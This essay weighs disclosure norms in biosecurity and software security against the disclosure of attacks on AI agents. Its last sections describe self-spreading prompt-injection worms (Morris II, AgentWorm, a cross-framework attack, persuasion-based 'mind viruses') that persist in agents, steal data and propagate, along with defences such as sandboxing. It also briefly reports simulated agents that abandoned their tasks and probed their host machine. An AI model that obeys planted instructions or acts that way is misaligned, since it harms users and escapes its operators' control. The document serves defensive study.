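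It is unclear whether anyone is using the US government's biosecurity advisory board. Its charter, filed on 7 April 2024, was due to lapse after two years unless the government renewed it. In September 2026, NIH's web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* still displayed the old charter, named five of a possible 25 voting members, and listed no meeting after November 2024. NIH announced an earlier renewal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018), but no notice of a 2026 renewal or of termination has come to light. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* counts 75 health department committees that the administration ended in 2025, and this board is not among them.

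The board probably still exists formally but is doing little or nothing. It has been idle before. In July 2014 NIH dismissed nearly half the board's members, and Begley and Morgan (2014) quoted a complaint that it had not met "in years". NIH's list of meetings has none between November 2012 and October 2014, but the list omits the H5N1 meeting of March 2012, so it may omit others.

The board's last assignment was to advise on computer models that could help design a dangerous pathogen, including when to release them and how to limit access. The government framed that assignment around its 2024 policy, which it has since replaced, and the July policy gives the board no role. The board had no secure place in the system even after Congress required it to exist, which is relevant to anyone considering it as a model for AI.

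### Who can avoid each kind of control

In 2012 scientists and editors chose to wait, though they could have ignored the advice. A grant condition is harder to ignore because breaking it costs money. The July policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deception. A researcher who signs a false statement about an experiment may therefore lose the grant and also face a fraud case.

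But these conditions bind only institutions that take federal money. The policy only encourages privately funded companies to set up equivalent review, though failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal funds. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. Universities with federal life-science funding must look for such work even when somebody else pays for it, and report it every year to their main federal funder, so the government learns about projects even when it has no grant to withdraw.

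Foreign research can also fall outside the ban, because American agencies can refuse to fund a laboratory abroad but can't stop its own government from funding it. Under a separate exemption for computational research, designing a new biological agent on a computer falls outside the ban unless a country or institution of concern is involved or the project includes a plan to make the agent in a laboratory.

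Private funding would leave a larger gap in oversight for AI than it does for biology. OpenAI and other companies pay for their own research on attacks, so a rule attached to government grants would leave much of the field uncovered.

Some American controls apply regardless of who funds the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the Federal Select Agent Program, under which the law requires people and laboratories to register before they work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The program covers only physical materials on an official list, so someone who only reads or publishes a method does not need to register.

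Members of Congress have proposed writing the funding review into law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act*, drafted in 2024, would create an independent agency to review federal spending on life-science research, and legislators introduced two bills for a similar board in March 2025. These bills would make the review harder for a president to change, but it would still cover only federal funding.

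Canada regulates laboratories rather than grants. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, a person or organisation needs a licence to work with most organisms that cause human disease, regardless of who funds it, and knowingly doing so without a licence is an offence. When they apply, research organisations must also explain how they will manage biosecurity risks. The licence covers the handling of pathogens and toxins, so the act, like the American programme, is not a system for approving papers.

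GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that few members of the G20 group of large economies had precautions for high-risk agents and research comparable to those of the United States. GAO compared documents and did not evaluate enforcement, so a country may be stricter or looser in practice than its written rules suggest.

### What journals do

Most of these controls apply before a manuscript exists, and the July policy leaves the final check to editors. It suggests that journals consider setting up a procedure for reviewing potentially dangerous work more closely than ordinary peer review does. Authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks.

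Journals had accepted some responsibility long before the H5N1 dispute. In 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that journals should change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. Two years later, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu, who had modelled a toxin attack on the American milk supply, after the health department objected to it. The editors heard the officials' case and then published the paper. The process was more orderly than the one Fouchier and Kawaoka went through, but it depended on a government official noticing the paper.

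*Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (2011), a survey by David Resnik and two colleagues, found that fewer than one in ten of the journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. Even fewer had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. This may be because dangerous papers are rare, but journals without a policy are also less likely to recognise them. The survey predates the H5N1 dispute, which may have made editors more alert.

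A refusal also has limited effect if the authors can send the paper elsewhere or post it online. AI researchers routinely release papers before a journal or conference has reviewed them, so editors would often be checking papers that were already public.

### Too vague, or too narrow?

Infectious disease scientists complain that the July policy is too broad and that they cannot tell in advance what it covers. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that stopping several broadly defined kinds of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

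The suspensions of 2025 partly support this complaint. A Chinese feature on the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects remain paused and that about half concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and did not directly involve altering a pathogen. Few people would expect a tuberculosis experiment to start a pandemic, but a treatment-resistant strain could still do serious harm, so these figures alone don't show that every suspension was a mistake.

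The opposite complaint is that review has caught far too little. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reported that the government's own advisers thought the earlier rules covered too small a share of the research. Only three projects were reviewed under the 2017 framework, which seems to support the advisers. But the low number could also mean that few scientists proposed such experiments, or that the prospect of review deterred them. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many borderline proposals the funding agencies considered but did not refer for review.

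The public cannot find out how many proposals the health department has changed or refused. GAO's 2026 audit found that the department told other federal bodies how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens, and what had been done about the risks, but did not report this more widely. In 2023, GAO had asked the department to disclose more about who conducts its reviews and how they apply the criteria, and it had not done so by December 2025. The department could publish the number of proposals it changed or refused without revealing dangerous methods, which may need to stay secret.

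The benefits are also hard to establish. The same auditors drew on eighteen publications and interviews with eight experts. They found broad consensus that the riskiest gain-of-function research endangers safety and security, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. That evidence is too limited to settle the question.

According to a Chinese feature article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the new rules could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. A list of pathogens gives researchers a clear answer but misses new dangers, while a test based on consequences can catch those dangers only if reviewers apply it consistently. Anyone drafting rules for attacks on AI systems faces the same choice, but a list of known techniques would become outdated much faster than a list of pathogens.

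The July policy includes two ways to learn whether its test works. Each year, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work posed no such risk, and it must publish a report on its recommendations. If the government sets up the body and the reports give numbers, outsiders will be able to see how often scientists, universities and reviewers disagree about the same experiment.

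## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed, and where AI attacks do not fit

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program can usually tell the company that wrote it, and the company can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. The biologists in the H5N1 dispute had nobody to notify who could make the virus harmless. Publication customs in software security depend on flaws being fixable, so they fit attacks on AI systems less well, because often nobody can fix those flaws completely.

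### From private report to public detail

The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define as telling the public about a vulnerability only after reporting it to the vendor and allowing enough time for a fix. A typical case goes like this:

1. The researcher privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw, often with a proof of concept.
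2. The vendor reproduces the problem and confirms it.
3. Both sides keep quiet during an embargo, the period between private notice and publication.
4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a patch.
5. The vendor or the researcher publishes an advisory that names the affected product and urges people to install the patch. The flaw normally gets a number in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities.
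6. Some time later, the researcher may publish the technical details, and perhaps an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw.

Researchers and vendors mostly argue about how long the embargo should last. A vendor that can postpone publication forever has little reason to hurry, so Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch. Otherwise, the team publishes them when the 90 days are up.

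In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced an addition to these terms. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now tells the public which vendor received the report, which product is affected, and when the 90 days run out. It withholds the technical details, any proof of concept and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. The team began this as a trial and was still running it in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed several flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

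### Full disclosure

Some researchers refuse to wait for the vendor. Under strict full disclosure, they publish everything about a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. Evgeny Legerov, founder of the Moscow security firm Intevydis, told Krebs on Security (2010) that he had worked with vendors long enough to conclude "it is a waste of time". He planned to publish flaws in widely used web servers and databases within weeks, some with working exploits.

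Vendors had given researchers reason to distrust them. In 2005 the software company Sybase threatened to sue Next Generation Security Software, a small British firm, for publicising a flaw in Sybase's database product. That summer Cisco tried to stop a conference talk about a serious flaw in the software that runs much of the internet's equipment. eWeek's *Security Firm May Stay Mum* (2005) describes both disputes and gives the researchers' usual argument that publicity forces vendors to fix their products. Project Zero's deadline applies the same pressure but gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before it is publicised.

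In a milder practice, which its supporters call full disclosure, the researcher notifies the vendor, waits for the patch, and then publishes everything, including the exploit. NGS did this in 2002, and six months later somebody used the exploit in the fastest-spreading internet worm up to that time.

### The Slammer worm

In May 2002, David Litchfield, a co-founder of NGS, found several flaws in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, while testing a German bank's security. He recalls in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* that he sent Microsoft an exploit with a short description, and that Microsoft reproduced the problem and agreed he could speak about it once the patch was ready. Microsoft released the patch in July. In August, Litchfield demonstrated his code at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas and warned that anyone who ignored the patch might be hit by the next big worm.

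The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. They saw 74,856 infected addresses, and the true number was certainly higher. Slammer was not built to destroy anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine failures. Emergency dispatchers in Washington state went back to pen and paper. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine was infected.

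Four days later the *Washington Post* quoted Litchfield as saying he would "probably no longer publish such code". Smith (2003) passed the remark to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, in *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post*, and suggested that Litchfield explain his changing views there. Litchfield (2003) replied the same day that he had compared the worm with his own code and found so many identical details that its author must have used his as a template. Independent researchers agreed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, describes part of the worm as "borrowed from published exploit".

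Whoever wrote Slammer borrowed only the break-in from Litchfield's code. His code also gave an attacker remote control of a single machine, which the worm left out. Slammer's writer added the part that looked for new victims and sent them copies of the worm. Litchfield thought this person clearly knew how to write exploits and had saved "around 20 or so minutes" by using his.

Nobody can check that estimate, because the police never identified the worm's author, and Litchfield had an obvious interest in a low figure. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in the code that chose the worm's targets, so its author may have been less expert than Litchfield supposed. But Litchfield described the flaw as trivial to exploit, and his estimate is plausible for a skilled programmer. We can't tell from it how much time his code would have saved a less skilled programmer, or whether such a person could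 have written the worm without it.

### What Litchfield concluded

In his reply to the mailing list, Litchfield said he was undecided about whether to keep publishing code. A day later he told Fisher (2003), in *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions*, that he would probably decide case by case and release code only after a grace period. By then more than 100 people had written to him, all asking him to keep publishing, though subscribers to a security mailing list are not a neutral sample. By 5 February he had decided to continue.

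Leyden (2003), in *Slammer*, printed Litchfield's reasons for releasing exploits, one of the fuller defences of the practice. His main argument was that a patch reveals the flaw it repairs. A skilled person can compare the old program with the new one, find the change "within minutes" and write an exploit soon afterwards. Thousands of people could do this, he wrote, so withholding the details would mainly hold back defenders. If the details are public, intrusion-detection vendors can update their products, administrators can adjust their firewalls, and scanner developers can add a test for the flaw. He also thought that programmers and executives respond to a demonstration when they would ignore a warning. Seven people who wrote to him had used proof-of-concept code to win a bigger security budget.

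The argument about patches has become stronger since 2003. Google analysts said in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) that attackers may now be using AI models to compare versions of a program and turn a published fix into an attack, so the skill Litchfield described is no longer confined to specialists. But his reasoning applies only where outsiders can examine the fix. When a company retrains an AI agent that runs on its own servers, outsiders cannot compare the old and new models to work out the attack. Withholding the details should therefore protect users of such an agent for longer than it would have protected users of SQL Server.

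Slammer is also evidence against the claim that demonstrations make people act. Litchfield guessed in 2010, from his firm's security tests, that nine in ten SQL Servers were unpatched before the worm and one in ten afterwards. If that is roughly right, few administrators installed the patch in the six months before the worm, despite a public warning and a working exploit, but most did within a few days of the outbreak.

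He later became more cautious. NGS began withholding details for 90 days after a patch, and by August 2005 it was considering publishing none. "How many times do you have to teach people about buffer overflows?" he asked eWeek, referring to the type of programming error that Slammer exploited.

Litchfield's 20-minute estimate does little to justify publishing a working self-propagating attack on AI systems. He released a way to break into one machine, and a stranger had to turn it into a worm. A researcher who releases a complete self-copying prompt has already done that work for an attacker.

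### Too many flaws to fix

Coordinated disclosure also needs people with time to check each report and repair the program, and in 2026 there were not enough of them. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities recorded during the year passed 100,000 in mid-November. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, while another tracker had 97,664 the next morning and put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. The article also quotes a VulnCheck researcher as attributing most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. Some of the increase comes from organisations adding old flaws to their catalogues, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explained in June.

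Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck knew of 1,363 that attackers had exploited, about 1.4 percent, and that share has stayed steady even as the total has doubled. (Google, which counts much more narrowly, had 141 for the first eight months.) A rising total therefore overstates the danger. But attackers are exploiting the flaws they do use sooner. The median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

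The security firm CrowdStrike found that where a public proof of concept existed, 88 percent of the attacks it observed began within 48 hours of the code's publication. The figure leaves out proofs of concept that attackers ignored, so we can't tell from it how often a release leads to an attack. But it suggests that defenders who wait for the release before they patch will usually be too late. Even the strictest patching deadline that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets for federal departments allows three days.

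The clearest record of the backlog comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which has used the company's AI models since April 2026 to search important software for flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, made from the project's public ledger as of 2 November. Anthropic had reported 4,866 flaws that were still unfixed, and another 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that only 15 of those fixes had been added since early September, while the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000.

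The ledger understates the project's results. It covers only open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that it omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. The ledger is probably also out of date, since VulnCheck itself credits Anthropic with 442 catalogued flaws, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, fixed 271 AI-found bugs in one release of its Firefox browser.

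Both the organizations that report flaws and the maintainers who receive the reports have too few people to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws by October. Maintainers then have to check again. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, had worked through 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November and found that 19 described no vulnerability. AI models can also write patches, but *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that two leading models from the first half of 2026 seldom produced a complete repair when tested on six serious flaws. Often the patch passed its tests but left another way to reach the same flaw.

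Deadlines are less effective under these conditions. The Next Web reported in July that Anthropic had published no updates and that more than 150 of its findings were past the disclosure date set by the company's own policy. Publishing on time would have exposed users to unrepaired flaws, but waiting removed the pressure that a deadline is supposed to apply.

In response, Stenberg's curl project has, since 26 October 2026, accepted private reports only for flaws of high or critical severity. It asks people to post the rest in public, where more volunteers can help. More than 90 percent of the reports it received in recent years fell below that threshold. A self-propagating attack would surely qualify for private handling under any such rule, but the researcher who reports one should expect to wait.

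### What the procedure assumes

Even with enough staff, coordinated disclosure depends on a vendor the researcher can identify, a flaw with definite limits, a patch that removes it, and users who install the patch. The SQL Server flaw met all but the last condition. AI systems fail to meet other conditions, and the result depends on who runs the model.

| Assumption | SQL Server in 2002 | Prompt injection against an agent on a company's servers | Prompt injection against an agent built on an open-weight model |
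|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable vendor | Microsoft | Usually several companies | The developer is known, but the people running copies may not be |
| A finite flaw | A programming error in one function | No: hostile text can arrive in any email, file or web page | No, and altered copies of the model may behave differently |
| A patch that removes it | Yes | Retraining and safeguards make success less likely | A new version may resist better, but old copies stay as they are |
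| Users who install it | Few did before the worm | The company can update everyone at once | Each operator has to replace the model |

Prompt injection fits the model of a finite flaw least well. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web-browsing agent, describes the places where an agent may encounter planted instructions as "effectively unbounded". The company considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month and advised organisations to focus on limiting the damage.

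OpenAI continues to work on defenses despite this. It has trained an AI model to search for injections that work against its agent, and it uses the successful ones to train a new version that resists them. It also adjusts its monitoring and other safeguards around the model. In December 2025, it sent a retrained model to every Atlas user after its internal search found a new class of attack.

That is a real repair, but a different kind from Microsoft's. Litchfield reports that the SQL Server patch was completely effective against reinfection. OpenAI says only that it can make attacks harder and more costly, and that firm guarantees are difficult because of the nature of prompt injection. A researcher who wants to wait for the fix before publishing therefore has no clear date to wait for. The researcher and the vendor can agree on a calendar date, as Project Zero does, or wait until the attack's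 success rate is low enough. Waiting for a lower rate is more sensible for an attack that spreads, since even a partial fix can stop an outbreak, but someone has to measure the rate and decide how low it must be.

A fix may also cover less than it seems to. If a company trains its agent to refuse one particular self-copying prompt, a reader could reword the published prompt and try again. The company would need to test variations as well as the original before agreeing to lift an embargo.

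Private notice can achieve more with a hosted agent than it did with SQL Server, because the company's update also reaches users who would never have installed a patch. Microsoft had a few weeks' warning in 2002 and released a patch, but most administrators ignored it. With the same warning, a company running an AI service could lower the risk for every user before the attack becomes public. This is the best argument for telling vendors first, even when they can't promise a fix.

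That argument fails for open-weight models because their developers cannot recall copies already in use. People also modify these models and pass them on, so a weakness can survive in the modified versions. An embargo still gives developers time to improve the next release and warn the operators they can reach. Companies that make the software around the model may also be able to help, for instance by making agents ask permission before they send messages. But there is no date by which most copies will be safe, so for these systems, withholding the wording of an attack indefinitely makes more sense than delaying it by 90 days.

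AI-driven worms also complicate disclosure because they can break in through flaws that vendors have already patched and announced. The researcher then has no new vulnerability to report. But the public and the vendors don't yet know that an AI model can find and use old flaws on its own, a problem that no single company can fix.

### Where to report a flaw in an AI system

Researchers who want to report a flaw have found the channels poor. People in security generally agree that the vendor should hear of a flaw before the public does, but machine-learning researchers never had much of a habit of warning vendors first. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) predicted that the two customs would clash if someone posted a paper overnight about a weakness in a widely used product. The CVE system for cataloguing vulnerabilities was also a poor fit. Cattell and colleagues note that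 when the firm Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's AI-based malware detector, an official coordination centre published a notice about the flaw, but it never received a CVE number.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, government bodies and independent databases. Many of the AI researchers interviewed for the study did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and what counted as a reportable flaw varied even within one company. Google, for example, sorts prompt-based attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its main reporting programme.

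The lack of sharing is the most serious of these problems for an attack that spreads between agents. The same injection may work on models from several companies, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors. If a researcher notifies only one company, the others may first hear of the attack when it is published or used. Companies also say that to decide what is urgent, they need to know whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to. Only two of the forms have a question about this: Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled software flaws that affect many vendors.

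Several groups have proposed a central point that forwards reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that organisations could subscribe to by topic, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report about a particular version of its Llama model. It also recommends legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Longpre and colleagues built a working system for forwarding reports after consulting 49 people at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher fills in one form with six required fields and can then send the report to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases. The system keeps a copy only if the researcher chooses to send the report on.

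This would make it much easier to warn every company whose agents might pass on the same text. Its creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for later the case of a flaw that passes from one model to others built on it, which is the usual situation with open-weight models.

Wide distribution is also riskier for self-propagating attacks than for most flaws, because each recipient of a full report has a working copy of the attack. A researcher could reduce that risk by telling every affected company that the attack exists and how well it works, but sending the prompt itself only to the few teams that can train or filter against it.

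## Prompts that copy themselves between agents: what researchers released

The Morris II team posted its paper on self-copying prompts in March 2024, when few people had connected an AI agent to their email or files. Four more demonstrations followed between March and September 2026. In March, Zhang and colleagues posted AgentWorm, first titled *ClawWorm*, which they had tested on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running personal agents. In May, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) described an attack that crossed between agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and files. In August, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread when one agent persuades another. OpenAI published a finding about its own models on 25 September.

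All five groups worked in simulations or on machines they controlled. They differed in whom they told and what they released.

| Demonstration | Test setting | Main result | Who knew beforehand | Released and withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | AI email assistants | The prompt spread and stole personal data | Google and OpenAI received the paper, but press accounts do not say when | Released a paper on the attack |
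| AgentWorm | OpenClaw agents on a private network | 63 percent success across five models | OpenClaw's developers, at an unstated date | Released measurements, method, defence tests and a "minimal implementation"; withheld parts of the attack text |
| Zha and Wang | Three unnamed frameworks in a testbed | Three successive transmissions across different frameworks | The maintainers of all three, at an unstated date | Released the type of weakness, overall results and a defence; withheld names, versions, attack text and scripts |
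| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Simulated teams and chains of agents | Ideas spread, though harmful ones did so less well | Anthropic, where two of the researchers work | Released code and sample transcripts |
| OpenAI | Simulated email, files and workplace chat | Single agents copied the injection into their output | OpenAI itself, for 90 days | Released examples and its plan for a fix; withheld the model that finds such attacks |

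### From email assistants to a working platform

The Morris II researchers tried their prompt on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, according to Elgan. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* reports that the worm stole social security and credit card numbers in these tests. The team sent its paper to Google and OpenAI to raise awareness of the danger, but it isn't clear whether the companies saw it before the public did. OpenAI replied that it was working to make its systems more resistant, and Google did not comment.

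The paper went online more than a year before it appeared at a major security conference in 2025, so peer review did not delay its release. The security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted the abstract in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*.

Zhang and colleagues dismiss the Morris II tests as "toy sandboxes" because the email assistants were simplified. They had an interest in making their own advance look large, but the difference is real. They ran unmodified OpenClaw software, and the OpenClaw project reported more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent kept the planted text, acted on it after a restart and passed it on.

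The March version of the paper reported a success rate of 85 percent, from 180 trials with a single AI model. The later version reports 63 percent, from 2,250 trials with five models. The first figure overstated the danger for most of the models tested later.

Even 63 percent is probably too high for the chance that one contact infects a real agent. Each trial allowed several attempts, and the test channels carried none of the ordinary conversation that might distract an agent from the planted text. Zhang and colleagues expect a real attack to spread more slowly, partly because people might notice the strange requests and step in. But in three of the five chains in the March tests, the worm infected every agent up to the fifth, where the experiment ended, so the tests did not show how far it could spread.

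### What Zhang and colleagues held back

The researchers reported the weaknesses through OpenClaw's security page on GitHub, where its code is hosted, "prior to submission" of their paper, but they don't say how long before. "Submission" usually means sending a paper to a journal or conference, which may happen well after it is posted online. In the ethics section of the March version, the researchers urged others to practise responsible disclosure but did not mention a report to OpenClaw. They mention the report in the later version, which includes data from 27 April. OpenClaw's developers may therefore have first learned of the attack from the public paper, though the researchers may have told them in March and only mentioned it later.

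It is also unclear what code the researchers released. Their introduction links to a "minimal implementation" and the materials needed to reproduce the work. In the ethics section, they say they have withheld parts of the attack text that would make it much easier to use, and will agree with OpenClaw on what to release after its developers have made repairs. Both statements can be true if the public implementation lacks those parts. The researchers say the release lets others check the work and build defences, but they don't say why they published an implementation before the repairs.

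The researchers defend publishing on the grounds that OpenClaw's code is public, so a motivated attacker could find the weaknesses in its design, and secrecy would leave defenders uninformed. This justifies announcing the attack and explaining how to stop it. It doesn't show that defenders needed an implementation of the attack, since the most effective defence the researchers tested is a setting that OpenClaw already includes.

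Zhang and colleagues told OpenClaw's developers about the attack, but their ethics section doesn't mention telling Hermes Agent's developer or the companies that trained the five AI models, who could also have helped. The researchers adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, another company's framework, and report comparable infection rates. Resistance varied widely among the models.

### A defence that almost nobody had turned on

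The effective setting is a sandbox, which confines an agent's tools to a disposable environment so that the agent cannot make lasting changes to its own configuration. With the sandbox on, no attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files that people had posted publicly, and none enabled the sandbox. Most of the files were templates or backups and only 14 came from active deployments, so they may not be typical of the platform's users. Many of the people who posted them had turned on a login requirement, but this does not protect against planted text that an agent has already accepted.

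Another of OpenClaw's controls lets an operator restrict which commands an agent may run. This cuts the attack's overall success rate to zero because the agent can no longer carry out the harmful task. But the agent still stores the text and passes it on almost as often as before, so the reproduction number, R, hardly changes. If a test measured only the damage, the attack would wrongly appear to be fully fixed. Anyone deciding whether a fix is good enough to end an embargo should ask for a measurement of spread as well as harm.

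Written warnings helped less. The researchers collected security instructions that OpenClaw users already gave their agents and tested three levels of warning on four of the models. The attack succeeded in 65 percent of trials without a warning, 55 percent with general advice to be careful, and 37 percent with the most specific instructions they could find.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw's developers turn the sandbox on by default. Most people keep the default settings, so this could protect far more users than a public warning would. However, a new default may break things that users rely on, and people tend to abandon controls that get in their way. One operator complained that approving commands by hand, a different safeguard, took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

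### Publishing the weakness without naming the product

Zha and Wang found 31 weak points across three open-source frameworks and showed that an attack could pass between frameworks without anyone adapting it to each. The attack needed no human action after the first planted message. It also got agents with more privileges to act for agents with fewer, and took data from the agents' workspaces.

The two researchers told the maintainers of all three frameworks before posting the paper, but don't say how long before. They call the frameworks A, B and C, and say they also left out the exact locations of the weak points, the attack text, the scripts and the version numbers. Their stated reason is to reduce the risk to users while the maintainers work on repairs. They promise to release the names and further material once protections are available or an agreed date arrives, but they give no date.

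Zha and Wang described the type of weakness but didn't name the products that had it, whereas Google Project Zero does the reverse. Naming the product lets its users take precautions, such as disconnecting an agent from group chats. Withholding the name makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target, but users of the three frameworks can't tell that they are affected. Attackers may also soon identify the frameworks, because the paper describes what they have in common and the number of popular frameworks is limited.

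Researchers also withheld some measurements. Zha and Wang compare how readily agents obeyed planted text in different positions, but they give the results only as "High" and "Lower" and leave the detailed figures for a later version. Defenders need success rates to decide how urgent the problem is, and it is hard to see how the rates would help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues published full tables of success rates while saying that they had withheld parts of the attack text, so it is possible to report the rates without releasing the full attack.

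Zha and Wang had a stronger reason to be cautious about their tools. They had automated the search for weak points, so other people could apply the same tool to frameworks beyond the three whose maintainers had received a warning. They described the tool in general terms but withheld the scripts and some of the tool's working details.

Zha and Wang did publish their defence in full. A framework using it tracks which stored material may have come from an outsider, and withholds that material from the model while the model can take risky actions. If the model must read something untrusted, such as an incoming email, the framework then blocks those actions or requires a person to approve them. Zha and Wang prove that this stops persistent attacks from spreading if the framework controls every relevant reading and action, always tracks where stored material came from, and does not let the model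 declare material safe. They also report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated.

But maintainers have to build this defence into their frameworks before operators can use it, and a system that gives agents direct access to files may also need changes to its operating system. Until the maintainers do that work, publishing the attack text would immediately help attackers while barely helping users.

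### Public code for a weaker attack

Papadopoulos and colleagues published their code in two public repositories. They studied persuasion, in which an agent adopts an idea and then tries to convert others. They consider the risk "real but currently limited".

In one simulation, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers gave one of them an idea to spread. The ideas ranged from concern for whales to the belief that AI should dominate humans. An AI judge read each agent's notes and counted the agent as infected only if the notes clearly advocated the idea. In the other simulation, a chain of agents met briefly, exchanged messages and lost their short-term memory between meetings.

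Benign ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief in AI dominance took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also spread much less easily through the team if the first agent could contact only one other. In one run, agents abandoned their work for the new cause and began to probe the cloud computer they were running on.

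A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune to the attack. Anyone who runs a team of agents can add such a warning without waiting for a vendor, so an embargo would have achieved little. Papadopoulos and colleagues hope their findings will help people design sturdier systems, and the public code lets them test their own agents.

Releasing the code also lets outsiders check the study's comparison of Claude with competitors' models. They have good reason to want to, because two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the two lead authors were in its fellowship programme. The study found Claude models immune to a harmful idea that spread on competitors' models. There is no sign that these ties affected the result, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did pick up some of the benign ideas.

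A warning that stops one self-copying prompt may not stop another. The strongest warnings that Zhang and colleagues tested still let AgentWorm succeed in more than a third of trials, partly because an infected agent gave the planted text as much authority as the warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that their examples are brittle and somewhat costly to make, and that larger groups of more capable agents may allow more infectious ideas to develop. Their judgement of the risk applies to the examples they tested in 2026, but the code will stay public after the models and the risk have changed.

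### OpenAI tests its own models

OpenAI found its self-copying injections with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. It found them in June while using GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The email and file examples worked on experimental versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and an example involving Slack worked on GPT-5.5.

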